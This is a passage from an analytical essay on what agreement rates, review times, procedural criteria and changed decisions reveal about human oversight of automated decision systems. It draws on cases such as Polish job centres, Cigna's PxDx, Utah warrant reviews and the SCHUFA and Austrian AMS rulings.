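### Changing the inputs

Counsellors entered most of the answers, so one who disagreed with the likely result could also adjust the answers, which was easier than overriding the result. Even counsellors who did not want to influence the result had to make many choices about what to enter. The list of 22 reasons why a person might have trouble finding work did not include homelessness or a criminal record, although jobseekers mentioned both. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that the answer to tick for a homeless person whom employers turned away for lack of an address was "too much competition". Another looked for a listed problem, such as poor health,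 that also applied to the person. A third approach was to make sure that the homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score.

Some counsellors went further and used the answers to steer the result. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) refer to "invisible discretionary practices" by which staff worked around the system without openly correcting it. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that staff sometimes adjusted a profile to meet the jobseeker's expectations.

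Jobseekers could also influence the result. Many had registered mainly to get health insurance, and some did not want the job centre's help. After the questionnaire began circulating online, Flaszyńska writes, some gave answers that would put them in the third profile so that the job centre would lose interest in them. The ministry's handbook allowed counsellors to change a profile when a person's attitude did not match their answers. If a counsellor did not notice the mismatch, the log recorded agreement with a result that the jobseeker had chosen.

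These accounts don't establish how often people changed the inputs, but even infrequent changes would matter. Suppose a counsellor disagrees with 50 of 1,000 likely results, changes the answers in 44 cases and overrides the profile in the other six. The log shows 99.4% agreement, about the same as the national figure, although the counsellor disagreed 5% of the time.

If the software saves each version of the answers, an auditor can look for answers that the counsellor changed just before the final score. Scores may also bunch on one side of the boundary between two profiles, because counsellors who adjust answers tend to stop once they get the profile they want. Another sign of adjustment is that two counsellors consistently tick different answers for similar jobseekers.

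Counsellors who change answers in response to errors are not rubber-stamping. But nobody reviews these informal corrections, and they make the records less accurate. If a homeless person's main obstacle is recorded as "too much competition", the record may mislead anyone who later uses the data, including the developers of a new tool.

### Tools fitted to past decisions

Developers often train a tool on decisions by the same people who will later review its outputs. Suppose caseworkers have decided 10,000 benefit claims and wrongly refused 300 of them, all from self-employed people whose income varied from month to month. Software that learns to predict the caseworkers' decisions will learn to refuse such claims. If the next 10,000 claims are similar, it will recommend about 300 wrong refusals, and the caseworkers will accept them because they would have made the same decision. The caseworkers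 could read every file and still agree with the software close to 100% of the time, with an error rate of 3% and a catch rate of zero.

Developers may also adjust a tool after launch wherever reviewers keep rejecting its outputs. These changes raise the agreement rate whether or not the reviewers are right. The tool improves if their objections are sound and gets worse if they are mistaken.

An agency can also rewrite a tool to fit the decisions it wants. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Risk Classification Assessment was designed to recommend whether officers should detain or release a person facing deportation. Reuters reported in 2018 that the agency had removed the recommendation to release the year before, to follow the Trump administration's detention policy. After that, an officer who wanted to detain somebody no longer had to overrule a recommendation to release them. A change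 like this, or one made to match officers' past decisions, can raise agreement without improving the assessment of risk.

Agreement can rise after an update because the tool now matches the reviewers' judgment more closely or because the reviewers have shifted toward the tool's. A developer who has kept the old version can run it on the new cases and compare its outputs with the reviewers' decisions on them. If the old version disagrees with the reviewers as often as it used to, the update probably explains the rise. If it disagrees less often, the reviewers may have become more deferential, or the cases may have become easier. Neither result shows whether the decisions are right. Checking that requires a standard that doesn't come from the same reviewers.

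### Errors that the reviewer and the system share

Reviewers and systems can also make the same mistakes even when neither has learned from the other. Suppose software calculates a claimant's income from a payroll record that omits a second job. A caseworker carefully checks the calculation against the same record, finds no error, and approves the award. More time or better arithmetic would not have helped the caseworker catch the mistake, because the record was incomplete.

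Shared errors make a second check much less valuable than it appears. Suppose software gets 2% of yes-or-no decisions wrong, and a caseworker working alone would get 5% wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only one case in 1,000. But if the caseworker's errors include all of the software's, both will be wrong in 20 cases in 1,000, and the caseworker, though just as accurate overall, will catch none of the software's errors.

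*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) measured shared errors among eight set-ups of one language model, GPT-4o. The set-ups differed in details such as whether the model saw examples or had to give its reasoning. Each sorted 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, and Yorke compared their labels with those of human coders. All eight set-ups gave the same label to about 908 questions. For 191 of these, or 21%, the human coders had chosen a different label.

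The human labels may be wrong, particularly for a question that touches on two topics. Eight versions of one model are also more alike than a person and a machine, so the result is most relevant to an organisation that has one AI system review another or gives its human reviewer a second AI opinion. If those systems come from the same model, their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy.

Human reviewers are most likely to share a system's errors when they use the same records or find the same things hard to see. The false face-recognition matches described earlier may be an example. An approval log doesn't show shared errors, and reviewers can't report errors they haven't noticed. These errors are discovered through sources that neither the reviewer nor the system used, such as the claimant's own payslips or a successful appeal.

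### Which cases reach the reviewer

Organisations often divide cases between reviewers by difficulty. Suppose a system gets 1% of 700 routine cases wrong and 20% of 300 difficult cases wrong. Assume that reviewers catch every error and never reject a correct output.

| Cases | Number | Wrong outputs | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 700 | 7 | 99% |
| Difficult | 300 | 60 | 80% |
| All | 1,000 | 67 | 93.3% |

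If the office sends the difficult cases to a specialist team, the ordinary reviewers will agree with the system on 99% of the cases they review. This arrangement is fine, but the 99% would not justify dropping review for all 1,000 cases. The Utah pilot's agreement rate likewise fell once the calculation included the cases the system had passed to physicians.

Leaving out difficult cases also improves measured accuracy. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight set-ups agreed, the main set-up's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although none of its labels had changed.

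Many systems do the reverse and send a person only the outputs the software has low confidence in. The number of outputs that reach the person can then depend heavily on technical details. Yorke flagged every output with a confidence score below 0.99 in all eight set-ups. The share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0% (about 11 to about 490 questions), although the set-ups differed in accuracy by only about two percentage points. In some set-ups, the method may have taken the score from a point before the model gave its final answer. Nobody reviewed the flagged outputs, so the experiment doesn't show what agreement rates would have followed.

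If an organisation counted unreviewed outputs as approved, its agreement rate could be very misleading. For example, if only 0.9% of outputs reach reviewers, the rate can't fall below 99.1%, even if the reviewers reject every output they see. An auditor can detect this by asking how many outputs a person opened and calculating the agreement rate for those alone.

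## What time, information and authority can show

The main laws and guidelines on human review deal mostly with the conditions of review, such as what reviewers know, what they can see and whether they can change the result. None sets a target agreement rate. These *procedural criteria* can determine which rules an organisation must follow. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a benefit. UK law has related restrictions and safeguards. A decision falls outside these rules if a person is meaningfully involved, so employers and agencies have good reason to claim that their reviewers' involvement is meaningful.

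### What the official texts require

Under EU guidelines on the GDPR, human oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) turns that phrase into practical questions, such as how many cases a reviewer handles each day.

*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists five criteria for human reviewers. Reviewers should assess the decision while they can still affect the outcome, be able to influence the outcome, have the discretion and authority to change it, have suitable training, and take the relevant data into account. The ICO expects reviewers to apply these criteria every time they make a decision about a person. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because they would leave some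 people's cases unchecked. Organisations should also keep a record of what the reviewer did. The consultation on the draft ran until 29 May 2026, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*.

California's privacy regulations, in force since January 2026, contain a shorter, three-part definition of human involvement. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers the oversight of high-risk AI systems. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and benefits.

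| | Time | Information | Competence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Not mentioned | All relevant data | Competent to change the decision | Can change the decision |
| ICO draft | Before the decision takes effect; no set length | Relevant data and factors | Trained in the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | Has discretion to alter the decision |
| Dutch draft | Enough for the decision; no set length | All relevant factors, including some the algorithm lacks | Able to make the decision and broadly understands the algorithm | Can overrule the output, and does so when necessary |
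| California | Not mentioned | The output and other relevant information | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Can make or change the decision |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Not mentioned | Can interpret the output correctly | Understands the system's abilities and limits | Can disregard or override the output, or stop the system |

Only the Dutch authority treats the length of a review as a criterion, and it adds that no single amount of time suits every decision. Article 14 mainly requires developers to build systems that people can oversee. A system could comply even if the person using it never intervened. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment on credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice considered how strongly a lender draws on the score, which is closer to the outcome criteria in the next section.

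### Agreement and the burden of proof

Binns and Gallo, two ICO staff members, wrote in the ICO's 2019 post *Automated Decision Making* that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a system's recommendation and must be actively involved. They added that if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated.

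Routine agreement alone does not meet this test. Suppose two benefits offices each approve 99.5% of their software's recommendations. The first office records which documents each caseworker opened, when, and what they noted. The second records only the approvals. If a regulator asks about the high agreement, only the first office can answer, even if caseworkers at both offices did exactly the same work.

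High agreement therefore shifts the burden of proof to the organisation. This is reasonable because the organisation chooses what its software records, while a rejected claimant cannot find out who opened the file. But a finding that decisions were solely automated may then reflect poor records rather than reviewers approving outputs unread.

Two Dutch courts disagreed about Uber's evidence in much this way. Uber had used software to detect suspicious activity and had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It told the Amsterdam district court that a specialised team investigated the activity the software flagged, and that two team members had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. Based on this explanation, the court found that there had been meaningful human intervention, according to the law firm De Clercq.

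In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding. Uber said its risk team in Kraków had investigated every case manually, but the court held that Uber had not shown this to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber had no personal contact with the drivers and did not hear their side. The court also had no examples or figures of the team speaking to a driver before deciding whether to make a deactivation permanent. According to Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers with a member who advised the drivers' lawyer, the court therefore treated the decisions as solely automated, which gave the drivers a right to an explanation.

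Uber had described a specialised team and a two-person rule, which would partly meet the criteria in the table, but it lacked evidence of what the team had done in these drivers' cases. The appeal court did not infer rubber-stamping from an agreement rate, and it did not establish that the Kraków staff approved fraud signals without reading them.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority has also fined Uber nearly €825 million over automatic suspensions and deactivations. According to *Automated decisions*, an account by the French regulator CNIL, the Dutch authority found no human intervention at all. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that Uber denies ever automating permanent deactivations.

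### Time

Very short review times can rule out careful review. The US health insurer Cigna uses a system, PxDx, that flags a claim if the patient's diagnosis is not on the company's list of accepted reasons for the test or treatment. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, obtained internal documents showing that Cigna's doctors used the system to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that the doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

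An average can hide a few long reviews among many short ones, but it still limits how many long ones there can be:

share of cases with a real review ≤ average time ÷ shortest time a real review could take

If a real review takes at least five minutes, an average of 1.2 seconds per case means that at most 0.4% of cases, or about 1,200 of the 300,000, could have received one. Even if 30 seconds were enough, the limit would be 4%.

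When nobody has timed the reviews, workload figures can set a similar limit on how long each one took. One Cigna doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If the doctor had worked on nothing else for eight hours every weekday, they would have spent less than ten seconds on each claim on average.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and that the reviews take place after patients have received care. A class action over the system began in July 2023. According to the court filing *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp 2026.08.24 JOINT STIPULATION* (2026), the two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026.

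The 1.2-second review time does not show that the denials were wrong. Alan Muney, the doctor whose team developed the system, told ProPublica that the system identified claims Cigna had a right to deny. If the list were accurate, most denials could be correct even though no doctor had considered them. A congressional letter about PxDx, also reported by ProPublica, cited a reversal rate of about 80% for appealed denials, but in a different Cigna product. People who appeal may also have stronger cases than those who don't.

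The best timing data on a larger group of reviewers comes from judges in Utah. In *Unwarranted Warrants?*, de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025) studied 33,465 search warrant applications that police submitted electronically between March 2017 and January 2020. No AI was involved, but the judges were in a similar position to someone who reviews a system's outputs, because they received finished requests and approved more than 93% of them on first submission and 98% eventually. The software recorded to the second when a judge first opened an application and when the judge decided it.

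The median review took three minutes and three seconds, and a tenth of the approvals took 57 seconds or less. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a nighttime search in which police could enter without knocking. The officer's supporting statement was nearly 2,700 words long. Reading it all in that time would have required a speed of about 3,500 words a minute, roughly 15 times the average adult's, so the judge almost certainly did not read the whole document.

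Most cases are less clear, because a judge may not need to read every word. Warrants for blood tests of suspected drunk drivers, for example, are often nearly identical. The researchers excluded these warrants and resubmissions, then looked at the remaining 1,863 that judges had approved within a minute. The median statement was about 1,000 words long, but only about 440 set out the facts of the case. The median review took 43 seconds. To read only the facts in that time, a judge would need to cover about 610 words a minute, roughly the speed at which people scan a text for particular words.

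Among approved applications, judges spent hardly any more time on long documents than on short ones (the correlation was 0.069), although length had a statistically significant effect once the researchers controlled for other factors. The median denial took almost seven minutes, compared with less than three for an approval. De Figueiredo and colleagues think judges expect to approve and finish quickly if everything looks normal. But a judge who denies a warrant must also enter a reason, and writing it may account for some of the extra time.

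The Utah judiciary disputes the study's methods and data. It says judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026). This conflicts less than it seems to with the study's median of about three minutes, because a few very long reviews can raise an average without affecting the median. In the researchers' data, the average fell from almost 23 minutes to about nine after they removed 17 reviews that had supposedly lasted more than 60 hours each. The median therefore better describes a typical review.

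A long review time is weaker evidence of careful reading than a short one is of hasty reading. The Utah clock kept running if a judge opened an application and then answered the phone, so it measured the maximum time the judge could have spent reading. Judges who had been prosecutors took about two minutes longer than other judges and were less likely to approve applications. They may have been more careful, but the study had no independent standard for whether their denials were right.

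De Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how long a warrant review should take. They read 231 randomly chosen approvals and found several with weak grounds, but they had expected most to be justified. They conclude that judges were not engaged in "a pure rubber-stamping exercise", but that such fast reviews will inevitably miss subtler problems. They base the first conclusion partly on judges having denied some applications, but that is limited evidence because a reviewer can also reject outputs at random.

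### Information

A reviewer who never opens a file can still catch an error that is obvious from the output. The Dutch Data Protection Authority gives the example of an algorithm that flags a very large payment as possible fraud because somebody misplaced a comma, which a person would quickly recognise as a typing error. The reviewer is certain to miss only the errors that can't be seen without the file.

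Opening a patient's file doesn't guarantee a better decision. Cigna refused to pay a $350 bill for Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D deficiency test because the test was not "medically necessary". He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor, who had apparently consulted his records, upheld the denial, writing that they did not show a previously documented deficiency. But van Terheyden needed the test to find out whether he had a deficiency, and it showed that he did. An independent doctor later decided that the test was justified, and Cigna paid.

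Software can record how long a document was on the screen, but not what the reviewer understood. The Dutch authority warns that too much data can overwhelm a reviewer. It also asks whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm. If a system flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, for instance, a manager may know that the worker had a dentist's appointment. A manager who sees only the clocking-in times would have no reason to disagree with the flag.

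### Training

Reviewers need to understand both the subject and the system. A doctor may know a lot about vitamin D but not know which diagnoses the software leaves out. The Dutch authority asks whether reviewers could make the decision without the algorithm, can recognise a probable error and know how often the algorithm makes mistakes. It also cites an Austrian ruling that organisations must train reviewers not to adopt an algorithm's results uncritically.

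A reviewer who lacks training may still be able to spot errors. In another of the authority's examples, a manager receives an automated warning about an underperforming employee and sees at once that it concerns the wrong person, but has never learned how to correct the system. Training would help this manager act on the error.

A certificate of training also doesn't show what a reviewer actually does. The ICO looked at employers that use software to score job applicants, and its *Meaningful human involvement* includes a case study of a hiring manager who was trained to review every score. The manager looks closely at candidates whom the software marks green, but only glances at those marked red before rejecting them. The ICO classes those rejections as solely automated.

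### Written reasons

If a reviewer leaves no written reason, the organisation may find it hard to prove that anyone assessed the case, even though the reviewer may have done so. Many people can check a routine claim thoroughly without writing anything down, but under the 2019 ICO test their employer is at a disadvantage if it cannot produce other evidence.

Written reasons can also come from a template. In Utah, a judge took 39 seconds to approve a search of a phone, and the warrant appears to have reused the text of the officer's application. The officer had entered the phone in the form's field for a place or person, so the warrant authorised police to seize "[a] rose gold iPhone" without naming its owner. Taken literally, it could have applied to anyone with a similar phone. The mistake was probably harmless, but the judge issued the warrant without noticing that it didn't name the phone's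 owner.

A reason is more convincing if it contains something the reviewer could only have learned from the case. "The evidence supports the recommendation" would fit any approval. "The March payslip includes a one-off bonus, so I used the February figure" is hard to write without opening the payslips, unless software wrote the reason too. Even a specific reason can be wrong, as the letter about van Terheyden's missing diagnosis shows.

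Reviewers also have an incentive to agree with the system if they must explain only their disagreements, as in the Polish job centres. An organisation could remove that incentive by asking for a short reason in both cases, or for a random sample of each. The Dutch authority wants reviewers to be able to justify accepting an output as well as rejecting it.

### Authority

A lack of authority is the most conclusive failure, because reviewers who cannot change a result, delay it or refer it to someone who can change it cannot correct errors, however carefully they read. An auditor can often check whether reviewers have this authority by reading the organisation's rules or trying to change the result of a test case in the software.

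Formal authority is much less informative. The Polish counsellors could correct the system's decisions but rarely did, and one recalled a trainer warning staff that the ministry would check corrections. The Dutch authority also asks whether reviewers face obstacles or penalties when they disagree, and notes that monitoring them too closely can discourage them from challenging the algorithm.

Under Uber's two-person rule, either employee could prevent a deactivation by refusing to agree, but the rule would offer little protection if the second employee simply trusted the first. To find out whether that happened, a court would need records of cases in which the two disagreed, or evidence that each had examined the facts separately.

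### One person's case

The main advantage of procedural criteria is that an auditor can apply them to a single decision. Suppose software marks 100 job applicants green and 900 red. A hiring manager studies the green applications carefully and turns down 20 of them, then glances at the red ones and rejects them all. The overall agreement rate is 98%, but the manager agreed with 80% of the green recommendations and 100% of the red ones. An applicant marked red cannot tell from the overall rate whether anyone considered her application.

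A better statistic would not fully answer her question, because even a manager who caught 90% of the software's errors overall might never have opened her application. Data protection law gives rights to individuals, so an organisation can't defend its decision about her by showing that it treated most other applicants properly. A record that the manager opened her answers, compared them with her CV and wrote a specific comment is evidence about her own case.

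Procedural evidence loses this advantage when an organisation reports only averages. If hiring managers spend an average of four minutes on each application, some may get 20 minutes and others two seconds. Cigna's average is unusual because it is so low that nearly every claim must have received very little time.

Procedural criteria can also help a manager work out why review is failing. A ten-second review of a long file suggests inattention, but more attention would not make up for a missing document or a penalty for overriding the system. An organisation can check many of these conditions before it launches a system, because the checks don't require past decisions or knowledge of which outputs are wrong.

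### Conditions without corrections

The main objection to procedural criteria is that a reviewer can satisfy all of them and catch no errors. A caseworker might spend 20 minutes on each claim, open every document, complete her training, write her own reasons and have the power to overturn any recommendation. Her catch rate will still be zero if she cannot recognise any of the software's errors. Ben Green, whose survey of oversight policies appeared earlier, argues that people generally cannot perform the oversight these policies expect. If he is right, better conditions may make a review look more trustworthy without making its results much better.

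The criteria can also rank reviewers in the wrong order. Suppose the software makes 100 errors in 10,000 claims, and an experienced colleague of this caseworker spends only ten seconds on each claim. He catches the 50 errors that are obvious at a glance and rejects no correct recommendations. He would probably fail a procedural audit that she would pass, even though he prevents 50 wrong decisions and she prevents none. The people affected by the other 50 errors could still reasonably complain that nobody had examined their cases.

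Organisations may also meet a criterion in a way that defeats its purpose. If a regulator required at least three minutes per case, a reviewer could open a file and do something else until the time was up. De Figueiredo and colleagues make this objection to a mandatory timer for judges, because police would wait longer for warrants but judges might read no more than before. They suggest random audits instead, in which other judges review some of a judge's decisions. The Dutch authority recommends tracking how often reviewers reject outputs, as a starting point for further investigation, and occasionally giving reviewers misleading outputs to see whether they notice.

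## What changed decisions can show

A reviewer who meets every procedural criterion but catches no errors leaves the software's results unchanged. An alternative is the *outcome view*, on which review is real if it changes results, and a person who always agrees with the system has not decided anything. European courts have taken a step toward this view by asking how much a decision depends on the system's output, which is harder to establish than how often the two match.

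### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender turned down a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she thought were wrong. The company gave her the score and a broad outline of the method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

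In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. The CJEU concluded that the score played a "determining role".

The CJEU also had a practical reason for treating the score itself as a decision. If only the lender's refusal counted, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to OQ, and the lender could not explain it because lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates it. The CJEU did not declare the scoring unlawful. The GDPR permits automated decisions in certain exceptions, and the German court still had to examine whether national law provided one.

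In a letter to parliament printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* ("Processing and protection of personal data", 2025), a Dutch minister wrote that a decision that depends mainly on an automated score counts as automated even if a person makes it. For that person's involvement to change this legally, they must be able to judge whether the output is right in the particular case, and know how the process works and influences the decision.

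### The Austrian employment service

Austria's courts had to apply this reasoning to a public agency with its own advisers. The employment service, AMS, had developed software that uses details such as age, sex, education and health to estimate a jobseeker's chances of finding work, and assigns the person to a high, medium or low group. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, people in the low group could use 90–95% of support measures but not some expensive specialised training. Advisers were supposed to discuss the result with the jobseeker and make the final assessment.

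In August 2020 the data protection authority banned the system from January 2021. Its main objection was that no law authorised this use of the data. It also argued that the service had shortened its consultations, so advisers might simply adopt the score. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020 because the service's guidelines, instructions and training left the final decision to advisers. The court said the case did not cover whether advisers would routinely adopt the score in practice.

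Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), waited for the SCHUFA judgment and applied it two weeks later. It held that the advisers' final say was not enough to settle the case, since the lenders in SCHUFA had the final say too. Instructions and training might show that the score was not the only basis for assigning someone to a group, but it could still be the decisive one. The lower court had not established which other factors advisers considered or how much weight they gave them. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof therefore annulled the ruling and sent the case back, without deciding whether the score was decisive.

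In September 2025 the lower court again ruled for the employment service. PPC Land reports that the court found the advisers' role to be "substantive" and saw "no indications" that they would treat the score as decisive. Advisers interviewed each jobseeker first and were trained to look for things the score left out, such as motivation, debts and housing. They could depart from the score, and sometimes had to. The software could not overwrite their corrections, and offices tracked those corrections so managers could step in if an adviser routinely accepted the score.

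Most of this evidence describes how the service intended the system to work. It is more detailed than the evidence the higher court had found insufficient, and it identifies the other factors. But PPC Land's account gives no figure for how often advisers in the pilot changed a score. Poland's counsellors could also correct their system but rarely did. It may have mattered that the Polish ministry could inspect corrections, while the Austrian offices were looking for advisers who never made any.

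By then, better evidence of the score's influence would have been hard to find. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the service had to delete all the system's data and that the project is over. The court did not allow an ordinary appeal, although Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one.

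### Reliance and agreement

When these courts ask whether a score is decisive, they are asking about reliance, meaning whether a different score would have changed the decision. Agreement shows only that the score and the decision match.

Suppose two banks each refuse 98 of 100 applicants with low scores. The first refuses them because of the score. The second checks each applicant's income and debts and would have refused the same 98 without any score. If one refused applicant's score rose and nothing else about her changed, only the first bank would lend to her. The high refusal rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a bank relies on the score. It would be stronger evidence of reliance if many of the low scorers had good incomes and few debts, because a bank making its own assessment would then have accepted some of them.

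Reliance can also be total when agreement is low. An Austrian adviser who thinks the software is too pessimistic might move everyone up one group without asking any questions. If the software puts 30% of jobseekers in the high group, they can't be moved up, so the adviser's agreement rate is 30%. Yet anyone who knew the software's groupings could predict all of the adviser's decisions.

The courts also use the word more broadly than Guo and colleagues, who apply it only to cases where the person's own judgment differed from the advice. The Dutch Data Protection Authority gives an example that fits both senses. An interviewer thinks a job applicant lacks leadership qualities but begins to doubt this after seeing that software scored the applicant 9 for leadership. If she accepts the score, the record will show the same agreement as if she had been impressed from the start.

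Relying heavily on a score doesn't necessarily lead to bad decisions, because the score may be accurate. But the GDPR's safeguards also serve purposes other than preventing bad decisions. Even if SCHUFA's score was right, OQ had an interest in learning why the lender refused her and in being able to contest the refusal.

### Three claims about a changed decision

An organisation that cites changed decisions as proof of real review may be claiming that decisions changed, that the review caused the changes, or that the review made the decisions better. Each claim needs its own evidence.

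Suppose software makes 1,000 benefit recommendations and 40 final decisions differ from them. In 25 of these cases, the claimant later uploaded a missing document and the software automatically recalculated the award. A caseworker changed the other 15 after reading the file. Nine of those changes corrected an error, and six replaced a correct result with a wrong one.

The organisation could truthfully report that 4% of decisions changed, but review changed only 1.5% of decisions, for a net increase of three correct decisions. An auditor has to know what would have happened without the caseworker to calculate the 1.5%. The auditor also needs a standard of correctness that doesn't come from the caseworker to calculate the net increase.

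### How good overrides are

Several economists have tried to measure whether overrides make decisions better. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whom they liked. Staff turnover is expensive in such jobs, so the researchers measured success by how long new employees stayed. After the firms introduced the test, new employees stayed about 15% longer.

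The researchers then looked at exceptions, such as a manager hiring a yellow applicant while a green one in the same pool was not hired. If managers made exceptions because they had noticed something the test missed, those who made more of them should have done at least as well as the rest. Instead, among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who made more exceptions hired employees who left sooner.

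This doesn't mean that every exception was a mistake. The researchers also couldn't observe how long the rejected applicants would have stayed. To partly address this, they looked at green applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired later, and found that they stayed longer than the yellow applicants chosen ahead of them. The comparison is imperfect because people who are still available a month later may have fewer other offers and so more reason to stay.

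Bail decisions also have missing outcomes, since a defendant in jail can't skip a court date or commit a new offence outside. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) addressed this by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges. Because judges saw similar defendants, the researchers could use lenient judges' results to estimate what would have happened if stricter judges had released more people. They then compared each judge's overrides with what the algorithm would have achieved alone.

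Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random, like reviewer C's in the earlier example. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and to overreact less to striking events. Averaging all the judges together would have hidden this group, and override rates would not have shown who was in it.

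These results depend on the estimates for defendants whom judges detained. They also measure success mainly by misconduct before trial, but a judge may have other legitimate concerns, such as how detention would affect a defendant's children.

Other studies found more value in human judgment. Ben-Michael and colleagues' *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024) used a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, and found that replacing the judge with the risk score would have made bail decisions less accurate. Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020) found that letting merchants at a car-parts retailer override a stocking tool reduced profitability by almost 6% overall. But the overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing, where past sales are presumably a poorer guide.

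Whether overrides help depends on the people, the tool and the type of case, so evidence from one workplace can't show whether they help in another. Before an agency uses an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, Green would require it to show with local evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions, and then to submit its case for public review.

Human reviewers can also improve decisions in ways other than accuracy, such as by reducing racial disparities. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) examines the work of staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of possible child neglect or abuse to investigate. If the staff had followed the algorithm alone, the investigation rates for Black and white children would have differed by 20%. With the staff's decisions, the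 difference was 9%. An evaluation that counted only correct forecasts would not have shown this reduction.

### Control without changed decisions

A reviewer can have control over decisions without changing any of them. A driving instructor may sit beside a good student for an hour and never use the second brake pedal. She still has some control over the car, because she would have braked if the student had failed to. An instructor who slept through the lesson wouldn't have used the pedal either, but she would have had no control.

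The philosopher Philip Pettit calls the first instructor's kind of influence *virtual control*. A factor has virtual control over a result if it has no effect while things go as they should but would take effect if they didn't. In *The Virtual Reality of Homo Economicus* (1995), Pettit used the idea to defend economists who explain behaviour by self-interest. People mostly act out of habit or custom, without calculating what they stand to gain. But if a habit went too far against their interests, they would notice and reconsider, so self-interest has virtual control over the habit.

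Pettit is careful about what a standby factor explains. It doesn't explain why the habit arose, but it does explain why the habit is resilient, meaning that it lasts only as long as it suits the person well enough and would return to an acceptable course if disturbed. An attentive reviewer of an accurate system is in a similar position. The software produces the correct awards, and the reviewer contributes nothing to any of them. What the reviewer adds is protection if the software starts to fail. (Control can have visible effects too, as when people who submit cases anticipate a reviewer's objections.)

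*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes a related condition, *tracking*, which requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts of its situation. In a benefits office, for example, the award should change if the claimant's actual income does. The condition concerns how the system would respond across a range of circumstances, so a system can meet it even if nobody has ever overridden an output.

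Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the condition to people and machines together, so very accurate software could satisfy it even if the caseworker at the end of the process were asleep. Their second condition, *tracing*, requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand it and their own moral responsibility for its effects, but that person could be a designer rather than the caseworker. To find out whether the caseworker's review itself adds control, one has to ask whether awards would still follow the claimants' real incomes if the software got them wrong.

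### An untested willingness to step in

One objection to virtual control is that anyone can claim it. The sleeping instructor can say that she would have woken up in time, and nothing in an uneventful lesson can show that she is wrong. If regulators accepted such claims, any reviewer with a good system could approve its decisions without checking them and still be excused.

But a claim that someone has virtual control can be false. The instructor has it only if she would notice the danger, her pedal works and she would press it. These requirements match the conditions for effective oversight in the Dagstuhl report by Langer and colleagues. A reviewer who doesn't meet all of them has no control over the error, even if they sincerely believe they do.

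The claim that a caseworker would catch errors is also too vague to check unless it specifies which kind of error and how often she would catch it. She might notice an income that is ten times too high but miss one that leaves out a second job. An auditor can check the claim that she would catch nine in ten misplaced decimal points by looking at how she handled real errors in the past, or by giving her files with misplaced decimal points. Without such evidence, a regulator has no reason to assume that she would step in.

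### Biased and directed overrides

Changed decisions also do not guarantee the right kind of control. Reviewers who override the system at random, out of prejudice, or on a superior's orders change results without responding to errors.

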